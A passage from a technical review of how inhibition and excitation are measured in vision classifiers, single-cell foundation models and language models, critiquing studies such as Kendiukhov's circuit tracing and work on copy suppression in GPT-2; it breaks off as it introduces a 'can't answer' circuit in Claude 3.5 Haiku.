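*aᵢ*(*p_c* − *y_c*),

where *p_c* is the predicted probability of the class and *y_c* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the predictions and the correct answers sum to 1 across the classes, so the gradients on a feature's outgoing weights sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, any increase in some of these weights must therefore be matched by decreases in others.

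Suppose a feature's weights to 1,000 classes start at zero, and 100 of them rise to 0.9. If a matching decrease is spread evenly over the other 900, those fall to −0.1. Ninety percent of the feature's weights are then negative, although the positive and negative weights have the same total size. Adding 0.1 to all 1,000 weights would remove every negative weight without changing any prediction, because a softmax's output stays the same when all its inputs shift by the same amount. A majority of negative weights in a classifier's last layer would therefore be weak evidence of how much inhibition the network needs.

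### Objects, backgrounds and the sign of a weight

Most neurons in the brain either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, a regularity known as Dale's law. Artificial networks are free to mix signs. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (2026), in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, measured how closely image classifiers nevertheless come to following the law, using what they call the Dale index. Papernotes' *Feature Segregation by Signed Weights in Artificial Vision Systems and Biological Models*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives the index of a unit as

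D = max(*p₊*, *p₋*),

where *p₊* and *p₋* are the shares of its outgoing weights that are positive and negative. It ranges from 0.5 for an even mix to 1 for a single sign.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that networks with a higher index in their output layer tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. These networks also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that consistent signs improve accuracy. The index also doesn't show which sign is more common, because a unit with 70% negative weights and one with 70% positive weights both score 0.7. A layer with equal numbers of these two units would have as many positive weights as negative ones.

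They then removed the positive or negative inputs to the units that represent classes. According to Papernotes, they removed the largest weights of one sign first, up to a chosen share of that sign's total magnitude. For each altered unit, they used an image generator and an evolutionary search to find images that activated it strongly. Removing the positive inputs broke up the objects in these images and their coarse structure, while removing the negative inputs preserved the objects and mainly changed the background textures. In intermediate layers, too, the units with the most consistently positive outputs tended to respond to compact parts of objects, and those with the most consistently negative outputs to features spread across the background.

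The method itself may account for some of this difference. A unit that computes ReLU(2*a* − 3*b*), where *a* and *b* are zero or positive, is activated most by an image with a high *a* and no *b*. If the weight on *a* is removed, no image can activate the unit, so the search has nothing to maximize. Removing the weight on *b* leaves the best value of *a* unchanged but lets *b* take any value. The object would remain and the rest of the image would vary, whether or not *b* had anything to do with backgrounds.

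The separation was clearer in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs, and it persisted in networks trained without labels. It vanished when the activation function didn't cut off negative values, which fits the same reasoning. According to Papernotes, this function was tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. With tanh, *b* can be negative, and a negative activation times a negative weight excites the unit. The best image then makes *a* as high as possible and *b* as low as possible, so removing either weight disrupts it.

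On real photographs, the separation between object and background is less clear. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) reconstructed an image of what each unit in a late layer contributes to a class. The images from units with positive weights retained both the object and the background, and so did those from units with negative weights. The result concentrated on the object only when Shu added the two sets together. This held for four convolutional networks on photos of birds and pets.

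Shu explains this by writing each unit's image as *CᵢB* + *δᵢ*, where *B* is a picture of the scene that all the units share, *Cᵢ* is how much of it the unit contains, and *δᵢ* is what is particular to that unit. If *wᵢ* is the unit's weight to the class, the sum over all units is

*B* Σ *wᵢCᵢ* + Σ *wᵢδᵢ*.

If the positive and negative weights in the first term balance, the shared scene cancels and only the particular parts remain. For example, suppose the positive units together contribute 6 at the object and 5 in the background, while the negative units together contribute −5 at both. The sum is 1 at the object and 0 in the background, so the combination singles out the object even though neither set of units did so on its own.

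The reconstruction may exaggerate how much the units share, because Shu tuned it to make their images add up to the original photo. But the tuning could only rescale and shift whole images, not add detail to particular places. In ViT-B/16, the full sum didn't concentrate on the object any more than its two parts did, so Shu's account may not extend to vision transformers.

The dog breed results from Hesse and colleagues also don't fit a simple rule that negative weights represent the background, because the patterns that inhibited the Border Collie unit were parts of another object. Context may be a better description, since it can include both the grass behind a dog and the snout of another breed.

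Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce looked for a similar separation in monkeys. They recorded from neurons in three areas of the visual cortex (V1, V4 and IT) and fitted linear models that predicted the neurons' responses from features in an image classifier's second-to-last layer. Removing the positive inputs from these model neurons changed what they represented more than removing the negative inputs did. According to Papernotes, the positive inputs alone predicted the recordings less accurately than the positive and negative inputs together, so the negative inputs did contribute.

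The signs in these models belong to the fitted weights, so they don't show which of the monkeys' neurons are inhibitory. In another experiment, which tested the cortex more directly, the researchers cleared the background around a neuron's preferred pattern, and the neuron responded more strongly. They think clearing the background probably reduced the inhibition the neuron received, but they inferred this from its response.

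### How many links are negative

These studies show what inhibition does in vision models, but not that there is more inhibition than excitation. The available figures are for raw weights, which are split about evenly between negative and positive. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez put negative weights at half of all learned weights in a typical deep network, and Papernotes gives a negative-to-positive ratio of about 1:1 for the inputs to the units that Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce studied.

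Even a careful count of negative weights would be hard to interpret, as detailed studies of InceptionV1 show. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines units that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. Most of the earlier neurons that feed one of these units, mixed3a:110, either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right or do the reverse. The same neuron can therefore excite or inhibit the unit depending on where in the image its pattern appears, so the connection between them has no single sign.

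Another approach is to remove as many connections as possible and see which ones a classifier needs. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, did this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance, and also changed how they divided the pruning among layers. The resulting circuits needed only 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. This suggests that keeping both signs is useful, but because the method was designed to preserve the balance, we can't tell from the circuits which sign would otherwise have dominated.

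*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces links between SAE features in vision transformers. The tracing starts from the features that most raise a class's score and works backwards through the layers, each time keeping the features with the largest total effect on those already chosen. This total is a sum of signed effects, so a feature that mainly inhibits the chosen ones gets a negative total and ranks near the bottom. This selection method therefore biases the circuits toward excitatory links.

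Even so, the circuits reached 94% faithfulness in the standard vision transformer. Faithfulness of 100% means that a circuit gives the class the same score as the full model does. The missing inhibition could still have mattered, because leaving out features that lower a class's score can raise that score above the full model's, and Kim and colleagues counted any result above 100% as 100%.

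## Feature links in single-cell biology models

The phrase "inhibitory dominance" comes from Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing study of two biology models. Kendiukhov traced 96,892 links between features and labelled 65 to 89% of them inhibitory, depending on the model and the cells. A link got this label if ablating the source feature lowered the target feature's activation. By the ordinary definition, these links are excitatory, and only the other 11 to 35% are inhibitory.

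A model with equal amounts of excitation and inhibition could still produce percentages similar to the corrected ones, because ablation detects excitation more easily than inhibition when most features are silent.

### How Kendiukhov traced the links

A single-cell foundation model learns from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. One of the two models, Geneformer, takes in a cell as a list of its genes ranked by activity and has 18 layers of 1,152 dimensions each. The other, scGPT, takes in the activity levels themselves and has 12 layers of 512 dimensions each. Both compute a separate list of activations for every gene in the cell.

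The features come from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which describes SAEs for every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Each SAE has 4,608 features for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. For each gene, the SAE keeps the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, a design called TopK. To label the features, Kendiukhov compared the genes that most strongly activate each one with databases of known biological processes. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry.

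To find the links from a source feature, Kendiukhov followed these steps:

1. Run a cell through the model and record the activations at every layer.
2. Use the source layer's SAE to find how active the source feature is, and subtract its contribution from the layer's activations. Everything else stays as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations.
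4. At each later layer, use that layer's SAE to compute every feature's activation in both runs. The change is the activation in the altered run minus the activation in the normal run.
5. Repeat this for 200 cells and calculate *d*, the average change divided by its standard deviation.

A pair of features counted as linked if |*d*| was above 0.5 and the change had the same sign as the average in more than 70% of cells. These two thresholds overlap because, if the changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 already means that 69% of cells change in the same direction.

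The procedure stores only the running mean and variance of the changes, so *d* seems to measure how consistent a change is rather than how large. If a target falls by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005, *d* is −2. If it falls by 1 with a standard deviation of 4, *d* is only −0.25, and the link doesn't count. Kendiukhov nevertheless calls *d* an effect size and its denominator a pooled standard deviation.

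These links also differ from direct connections because the source and target can be up to 17 layers apart, and the measured effect includes every path between them. If A excites B and B excites C, the procedure can therefore record a third link, from A to C.

### Most of the links are excitatory

Kendiukhov ran the procedure in four conditions, using either K562 cells (a human leukemia line) or cells from Tabula Sapiens (an atlas of many human tissues).

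| Model | Cells traced | Cells used to train the SAEs | Target fell ("inhibitory") | Target rose ("excitatory") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Geneformer | K562 | Both | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geneformer | Tabula Sapiens | Both | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| scGPT | Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 65.5% | 34.5% |

Across all four conditions, the target fell in about three-quarters of the links, which means that the source had been raising it.

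Kendiukhov likewise interprets the majority of links as dependence, meaning that later features lose activity when they lose a source they need, and the minority as release from suppression, which is disinhibition in the usual sense. The examples fit this interpretation, including the strongest link in scGPT, which runs from a feature for protein breakdown to one for the organization of chromatin, the material that packages DNA. This link is labeled "inhibitory" because its *d* is −8.19, but Kendiukhov describes the first feature as driving the second.

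The problem is therefore mainly with the label, but an engineer who read only that inhibition dominates would expect switching off a feature in Geneformer to activate many others. In Kendiukhov's experiments, switching off a feature mostly made others less active.

The effects on Geneformer's output are consistent with this. Kendiukhov ablated 50 features in layer 11, one at a time, and measured the scores the model gives to genes. Scores fell by 0.116 on average for genes that matched the ablated feature's label and by 0.005 for other genes. A similar test on scGPT found no such difference, but it used an activity level of 1 for every gene because the real levels were no longer available.

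The reason the percentages differ between conditions is less clear. Kendiukhov suggests that features in scGPT compete more, and that the 89.4% figure reflects cell types unfamiliar to Geneformer, for which it has fewer redundant features. But half of the training data for the SAEs in that condition came from Tabula Sapiens, and scGPT had the lowest share of falls on cells from the same atlas, so unfamiliar cells can't be the whole explanation. The closest comparison between the two models is 89.4% for Geneformer against 65.5% for scGPT, a wider gap than the 80% against 65% that Kendiukhov emphasizes.

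### Why ablation favors excitatory links

Almost every feature in these SAEs is inactive at any moment, and an inactive target feature's activation can't fall any further. In Geneformer, 32 of 4,608 features (0.7%) are active for a given gene. Falls can still outnumber rises, even though most features have room only to rise, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose that without the source, the pre-activations of later features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature is active when its pre-activation exceeds 2.46, so 0.7% of features are active. Suppose the source then adds 0.5 to the pre-activations of half the features and subtracts 0.5 from the rest, so that it excites and inhibits equal numbers of features with equal strength.

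With the source present, 2.5% of the features it excites are active, and ablating the source lowers all of them. Among the features it inhibits, ablation can raise only the 0.7% that are active without the source. Decreases therefore make up 2.5 of every 3.2 changes, or 78%. This share would be 91% if the source added or subtracted 1 instead of 0.5, and close to 50% if the source were very weak.

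The imbalance arises because excitation helps to make its targets active, where ablation can detect it, while inhibition tends to keep its targets silent.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including the averaging over cells and Kendiukhov's thresholds, and no one has tested it on these models. But it shows that a majority of 65 to 89% is compatible with an even balance of excitatory and inhibitory connections. Whatever the reason for the majority, an engineer who ablates a feature will still see more features weaken than strengthen.

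The TopK design may distort the count further. Since an SAE keeps a fixed number of features, one that drops out of the top 32 always makes room for another. Here is how this would work with an SAE that keeps only two features:

| Feature | Pre-activation before | Pre-activation after | Activation before | Activation after | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
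| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | +2.9 |

Ablating the source slightly lowers B's pre-activation and doesn't change C's. But C takes B's place, so the source appears to have been inhibiting C. This inhibition exists only in the SAE that Kendiukhov used to measure the model, not in the model itself.

It is unclear whether such swaps make falls or rises look more common overall. Each swap produces one fall and one rise, which by itself would push the count towards an even split. But the feature that drops out may be the same in most cells, while its replacement varies from cell to cell. In that case, only the fall would pass the 70% threshold. Kendiukhov doesn't test for swaps. Measuring the later features before the SAE discards all but 32 of them would show how much the swaps matter.

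Some of the excitatory links may also involve little computation. When Kendiukhov subtracts a source's direction at one layer, skip connections carry the altered activations forward, so the activation of a later feature with a similar direction falls even if the layers in between do nothing. In scGPT, for example, 16 of the top 50 circuits connect an early feature for the proteasome, the cell's machinery for breaking down proteins, to later proteasome features. Kendiukhov found that only 2 to 3% of features have a close match in the next layer, but a partial overlap could be enough to produce a link because *d* measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large.

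### Which links the percentages cover

Kendiukhov traced only 30 source features per layer, choosing those with the most and strongest matches in the biological databases. These features represent well-known processes such as cell division and DNA repair, on which many later features might depend. Features without a clear label might have a different mix of excitatory and inhibitory links.

The percentages may also exclude most of the links that passed the thresholds. For scGPT, Kendiukhov reports 49,777 links from features in layer 0, 41,409 from layer 4 and 11,361 from layer 8. These add up to 102,547, but the reported total is 31,380. The layer totals for the main Geneformer condition also exceed its overall count of 52,116.

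According to the paper, the overall count combines all significant links from the different source layers. Combining layers can't explain the difference between the totals, because each source feature belongs to only one layer, so no link is counted twice. The seven most connected features in scGPT together have 30,777 links, which would leave only 603 for the other 83 source features if the smaller total were complete.

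The most likely explanation is an unstated limit of 50 links from each source feature to each later layer. In scGPT, layers 0, 4 and 8 are followed by 11, 7 and 3 layers. With 30 source features in each of the three, there are 630 pairs of a source feature and a later layer, so the limit would allow at most 31,500 links. The reported total is only 120 lower. Geneformer's total of 52,116 is also somewhat below the maximum this limit would allow.

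If this is right, the 65.5% figure for scGPT describes only the strongest 31% of its significant links. The mix among the weaker links is unknown and could well be different, since links to targets that were already very active may tend to get larger scores.

### Comparison with real gene knockdowns

Biologists can use CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells, to test whether that gene affects another. Kendiukhov compared the links between features with a published CRISPRi experiment that turned down 2,023 genes one at a time in K562 cells. To get predictions about genes from these links, Kendiukhov paired the ten most important genes of each source feature with the ten most important of its target.

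The feature links produced 282,250 gene pairs that could be checked against the experiment. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of them, and for 57.3% of the pairs that came from links found in both models. The predicted strength of an effect had almost no correlation with the measured strength (0.038). Kendiukhov also checked whether turning down a gene affected its predicted targets more often than other genes. It did for 36 of 599 genes at the 5% significance level, but about 30 would pass by chance.

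Even the 56.4% may overstate the agreement. Kendiukhov compares it with 50%, which is the right baseline only if the predicted or the measured changes are evenly split between increases and decreases. If 80% of the predicted changes and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, their signs would agree 56% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

Kendiukhov had found a similar result in an earlier test, which ran data from cells with one gene turned down through Geneformer. For 92 of 100 genes, at least one feature responded. But 48 of these genes produce transcription factors, proteins that control other genes, and the responding features matched the known targets of only 3 of them. SAEs trained on a wider range of cells raised this to 5. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have mostly learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which.

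Kendiukhov's measurements of the links inside the models could still be right despite the mismatch, because the ablations were real interventions on those models. But we can infer little about living cells from a link's sign. If a cell-division feature inhibits a DNA-repair feature in Geneformer, this is hardly evidence that cell division suppresses DNA repair.

### Tracing every feature in one layer

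In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov traced the effects of all 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 that were active at least 0.1% of the time on layers 6, 11 and 17, rather than choosing source features by their labels. The study found 1,393,850 links, about 2.5% of all possible pairs. Half of the features had 284 links or fewer, while 72 had more than 1,000.

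Kendiukhov doesn't report how many of the new links are excitatory and how many are inhibitory, although the calculation gives every link a sign. That breakdown would have been a good test of whether well-labelled features have an unusual balance of signs. Without it, the larger number of links neither supports nor undermines the earlier percentages.

The follow-up argues that choosing features by their labels introduced a bias, because 8 of the 20 most connected features (40%) have no label. But about 46% of all the features traced have no label, so the most connected features are slightly more likely than average to be labeled.

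Its comparison with the first study also contains a mistake. Kendiukhov attributes the earlier 52,116 links to 30 features, an average of 1,737 each. But the original condition used about 24,800 model runs on 200 cells, or 124 per cell, which fits 120 source features plus one normal run for each of four layers. With 120 features, the average is 434 links each, and even that would be too low if the total included only 50 links per later layer.

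To save computing time, Kendiukhov used 20 cells for each feature instead of 200 but kept the same thresholds, so more pairs can pass by chance. If a target's changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, *d* will exceed 0.5 in either direction about 4% of the time with 20 cells, and almost never with 200. The 70% rule removes some of these false links, and many pairs don't change at all. Chance also can't explain why layer 6 received 50% of the links and layer 17 only 18%. Still, a noticeable fraction of the 1.39 million links could be noise.

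### Ablating several features together

The follow-up also tested whether the effects of single ablations predict the effect of ablating several features at once. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three features, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups, all three features belonged to the same biological process, such as cell division or metabolism. For each group, Kendiukhov ablated the features one at a time, in pairs and all together, and measured the effects on layer 17 in 200 cells. The study compares them with the ratio

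*R* = |*d*(ABC)| / (|*d*(A)| + |*d*(B)| + |*d*(C)|),

where *d*(ABC) is the score for ablating all three. A ratio below 1 means that the joint score is smaller than the sum of the single scores. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. Of 5,000 measurements on targets, 94.1% were below the sum, 5.8% were about equal to it and only seven were above it. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is highly redundant.

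But *d* values don't add, even when the underlying effects do. Suppose that ablating A lowers a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and that ablating B independently does the same. Each score is −1. If the effects add perfectly, ablating both lowers the target by 2 on average, but the standard deviation rises only to √2, or about 1.41. The joint score is therefore −1.41, which is 0.71 of the sum of the individual scores. For three such features, the ratio is 0.58. These ratios are very close to those Kendiukhov found, even though the features in this example aren't redundant.

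This objection holds only if *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, as the first study's procedure implies. If Kendiukhov instead divided by the ordinary variation in the target's activity, the denominator would stay about the same, and the low ratios would be evidence that joint effects are weaker than the sum of the individual effects. The average changes would settle the question, but the study reports only ratios of scores.

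One result suggests that we can learn little about shared biology from the scores. The eighth group combined features for DNA repair and cell division. If the ratios were low because features of the same process duplicate one another, this mixed group should have had a higher ratio than the others. Its ratio was 0.56, lower than the average of 0.59 for the other seven.

Even if joint effects really are weaker than the sum, redundancy may be the wrong explanation. Compare a target that needs both of its sources with one that has a backup, like the small network from Shrikumar and colleagues:

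| | Needs both: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Has a backup: 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value, with *a* = *b* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change after ablating *a* | −1 | 0 |
| Change after ablating *b* | −1 | 0 |
| Change after ablating both | −1 | −1 |

When the target needs both sources, removing either one silences it and removing the other has no further effect, so the joint effect is half the sum of the single effects. When either source can back up the other, the joint effect is larger than the sum. Kendiukhov takes the near absence of such larger joint effects to mean that Geneformer has no gates that need several features at once. But the table shows that such a gate would make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

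Chains of features are another possibility. If a layer 0 feature excites a layer 5 feature, ablating the first removes some of the second's activity, which leaves less for the second ablation to remove. Such chains are quite likely because every group contained features from three layers.

These explanations imply different ways to remove an ability from a model. Deleting one feature is enough if the ability needs every feature in the group, but if the features are backups for one another, deleting one has no effect and the engineer has to find them all.

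### Steering Geneformer

Kendiukhov also tried strengthening features instead of removing them, using 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If a feature's activity indicated its effect, strengthening any of the 14 should make the model treat an immature cell as more mature.

For each feature, Kendiukhov took the least mature 30% of 481 immune cells, kept those in which the feature was active, and multiplied its activation by 5. This adds four times the feature's normal contribution to the layer's activations. Kendiukhov judged success by whether the model's output moved closer to the gene activity typical of mature cells and further from that of immature ones.

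| Layer | Features tested | Features that increased maturity on average | Share of cells that became more mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 to 54% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 43 and 91% |
| 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 44% |
| 17 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Nine of the 14 features had the opposite effect to the one their activity would suggest. Strengthening one feature in layer 11 made every cell less mature, even though the feature was more active in mature cells. A feature's layer predicted its effect better than its activity did, at least at the end of the network, where all three features had the expected effect.

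Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that early layers maintain immature states and the last layer drives cells towards maturity. A simpler explanation for the last layer, layer 17, is that its features affect the output directly, with no later features to excite or inhibit. The effect of a layer 0 feature passes through 17 more layers, any of which could reverse it. Inhibitory links could cause such reversals, but Kendiukhov didn't trace the paths from these features to the output, so the experiment doesn't show whether they do. Multiplying an activation by 5 may also push it well outside its normal range, where later layers could react in unusual ways.

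The effects were small. The measure is a difference between cosine similarities, which range from −1 to 1, and none of the 14 features moved it by more than 0.003 on average. The study didn't steer any layer 17 features unrelated to maturity, so strengthening almost any feature in that layer might have moved cells in the same direction.

### Signs and competition in other biology models

Other methods for tracing links in biology models follow the usual sign convention, in which a negative value means inhibition. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), for example, calculates one feature's contribution to another much as Ameisen and colleagues do for language models. For a simple direct link, this contribution would be negative when Kendiukhov's *d* is positive, so anyone combining the two kinds of results would have to reverse one set of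 signs.

Researchers have also applied transcoders to protein models. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns to represent proteins, and *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026) studies ProGen3, which generates new ones. Researchers could therefore use the same signed measure to compare protein models with single-cell models.

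*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how a prediction can be held back without any feature inhibiting it. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and nearly all of them start with methionine. The paper examines how ESM2-8M, a small protein language model, predicts this first amino acid. With the first amino acid hidden, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences. The other six each consisted of a single amino acid repeated many times, and the model ranked methionine second for all of them.

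To see why, Jedryszek and Crook placed chains of the amino acid alanine after the hidden position. As the chain grew, alanine's score rose until it overtook methionine's at about nine or ten repeats. Methionine's score hardly changed, and its probability fell only because alanine took a larger share of the softmax total.

They then removed everything except the components needed to predict methionine. This reduced model predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the sequence, compared with 0% for the full model. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the increase to the loss of competing predictions, which fits the alanine experiment, although in an ablation study it would look like release from inhibition. However, the alanine experiment tracked the score for methionine only at the first position, so some of the removed components may have lowered that score elsewhere.

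The model also has components that depend on each other. Its prediction of methionine comes mostly from two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. With only the earlier head in place, the model predicted methionine for 50% of sequences, and with only the later one, for 5%. With both, it did so for all of them, because the later head relies on the earlier one to identify the first position. Restoring both heads therefore had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is consistent with the results from Geneformer, because Jedryszek and Crook were adding components while Kendiukhov was removing them. When a target needs two sources, restoring both has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone, but removing both has a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone.

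## Inhibition in language models

In GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, one attention head mainly lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat. Researchers have documented this head in more detail than any other inhibitory component of a language model. They have also found neurons that suppress particular words, and features in a larger model that switch off a default tendency to decline questions.

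These cases show that inhibition serves a function in language models, but not how common it is. The few existing counts measure different things, and none shows an inhibitory majority across a whole model.

### Heads that lower the score of copied words

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the head while studying how the model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". They measured the model's preference as the score (or logit) of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of the sentences.

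To find the heads that act directly on the output, they replaced each head's direct contribution with its contribution in a sentence with three unrelated names. This sharply reduced the difference for three heads, because these heads copy "Mary" to the output. It increased the difference for two others, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10. The team called these two heads negative name movers because they had been lowering the score of the right answer.

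The effect also appears outside these sentences. The team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and reversed the sign of the result. For the two negative heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

The same circuit contains another kind of inhibition, which helps the model answer correctly. Four heads make the copying heads attend less to "John", so the copying heads copy "Mary" instead. These four heads change where other heads attend, while the negative name movers act directly on the scores.

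Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculated that a model might learn to lower the score of a correct answer to hedge against confident mistakes. A year later, in *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. This prediction makes head 10.7 attend to the earlier "love" and lower that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about Mary and John, the copied word is the correct answer, so the head looks harmful there, although it improves the model's predictions overall.

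The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores fall the most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head attends more strongly to it than to any other.

To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They compared how far the model's predictions moved (*D*₁) with how far they moved when the researchers replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average (*D*₂). The share explained, 1 − *D*₁/*D*₂, was 76.9%. This figure covers the effect of only one of the model's 144 heads, and the account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

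It is less clear what the head is for. By one of their measures, it makes the model less overconfident. But they also write that removing it makes the model underconfident, which would be the opposite effect. The same test of the weights picked out two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and the team found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models from a different developer. (Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, since a suppressing head has less to suppress once the copying heads are gone.)

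### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues proposed, among other theories, that early layers learn to copy words indiscriminately and that suppression develops to correct this. They suggested testing the theory by looking at models partway through training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have since studied Pythia models this way in *Copying Before Suppression*, using sentences like the one about Mary and John.

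Early in training, the models tend to rank the wrong name above the right one. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name higher only 31.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The same dip appeared in all nine additional training runs of that size. The model's predictions of ordinary text kept improving during the dip, so the problem did not show in its overall loss.

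Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copy the repeated name, and replacing these heads' outputs with averages improved the model's preference in all four models they tested. The head that strongly suppresses the repeated name at the end of training had hardly begun to do so at this stage. In the 160-million-parameter model, less than 1% of its attention went to the name's first or second mention. Transplanting the head's fully trained weights into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the improvement in preference that occurred over the rest of training, depending on the model's size. Suppression therefore seems to explain a good part of the recovery, but not all of it.

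The effect of an intervention can also change sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" with random ones of the same size. In the early model, this raised the average difference between the right and wrong names from −0.75 to +0.17. In the finished model, it lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34. Someone who tested only the early model would have concluded that this part of the computation was harmful.

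Copy suppression doesn't always correct an earlier mistake. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which the suppressing head works alongside the copying head instead of after it. The suppressing head never receives the copying head's output, so it can't respond to errors in it. It appears to make small adjustments to what the copying head does.

Suppression can also be the smaller part of a mechanism. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models handle phrases such as "not Europe" in two ways. They lower the scores of words related to Europe, and they build a representation of what lies outside Europe, which raises the scores of words that fit it. Attention in the middle layers suppressed words related to the negated term in just over 30% of examples, but it built the negated meaning more often, and the paper concludes that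 this excitatory route is more important.

### Neurons that suppress words

A transformer has blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, between its attention layers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that these neurons both promote and suppress words in late layers. An influential earlier view was that they build up a prediction by promoting suitable words.

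Prediction and suppression neurons can be identified by comparing each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that raises each token's score. For most tokens, the match is close to zero. A prediction neuron has strongly positive matches with a small set of tokens, such as all the words that begin in a certain way, while a suppression neuron has strongly negative matches with a small set. Both kinds appeared in five GPT-2 models and five Pythia models, mostly in the second half of the network, and the share of suppression neurons rises near the very end.

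Later papers have found both kinds in newer models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) locates them in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models that run some of their layers several times, these neurons tend to be in the final part of the network, which runs only once.

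In models that use SwiGLU, though, the names can be misleading, because a neuron's activation can be negative. A "suppression" neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of −3 to a token raises that token's score by 6. Counting suppression neurons in such a model therefore means little unless the sign of their activations is also known.

Ablation avoids this problem. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that are often important on the same prompts. They scored neurons for importance on ten million prompts, used the scores to form the groups, and then ablated each group on new prompts.

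One group consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress the word "fraction" and related words. After the words "we could conceivably give", "fractions" was the model's top prediction, with a probability of 21%. Without the two neurons, the probability rose to 74%, which means they had been reducing the word's odds by a factor of nearly 11.

Many of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found act on particular tokens in this way, either suppressing them or promoting common expressions such as "each other". Their search probably missed some suppression because it left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where suppression neurons are likely to be common. The important neurons in those layers were harder to separate into small groups. The groups they did find explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, so they account for only a small part of the model's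 behavior.

Whether neurons promote or suppress words is also partly a matter of description. Another of their groups has six neurons that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising the scores of all these words by 2 changes the probabilities exactly as lowering the scores of all other words by 2 would. Suppression is the simpler description when neurons make a single word such as "fraction" less likely, but either description works for a choice between two large groups of words.

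Some inhibition in language models is only weakly selective. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) studies how an MLP partly cancels what the previous layer's MLP added. In seven models, this cancellation was 1.11 to 1.48 times as strong for the token's own addition as for one taken from a different document. It is therefore somewhat tailored to the token, but most of it would apply to an unrelated addition as well. Someone searching for pairs of features in which one inhibits the other could easily mistake this general cancellation for a specific relationship.

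### The default "can't answer" circuit

Inhibition can also affect whether a model answers a question. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a circuit that works this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to the output.

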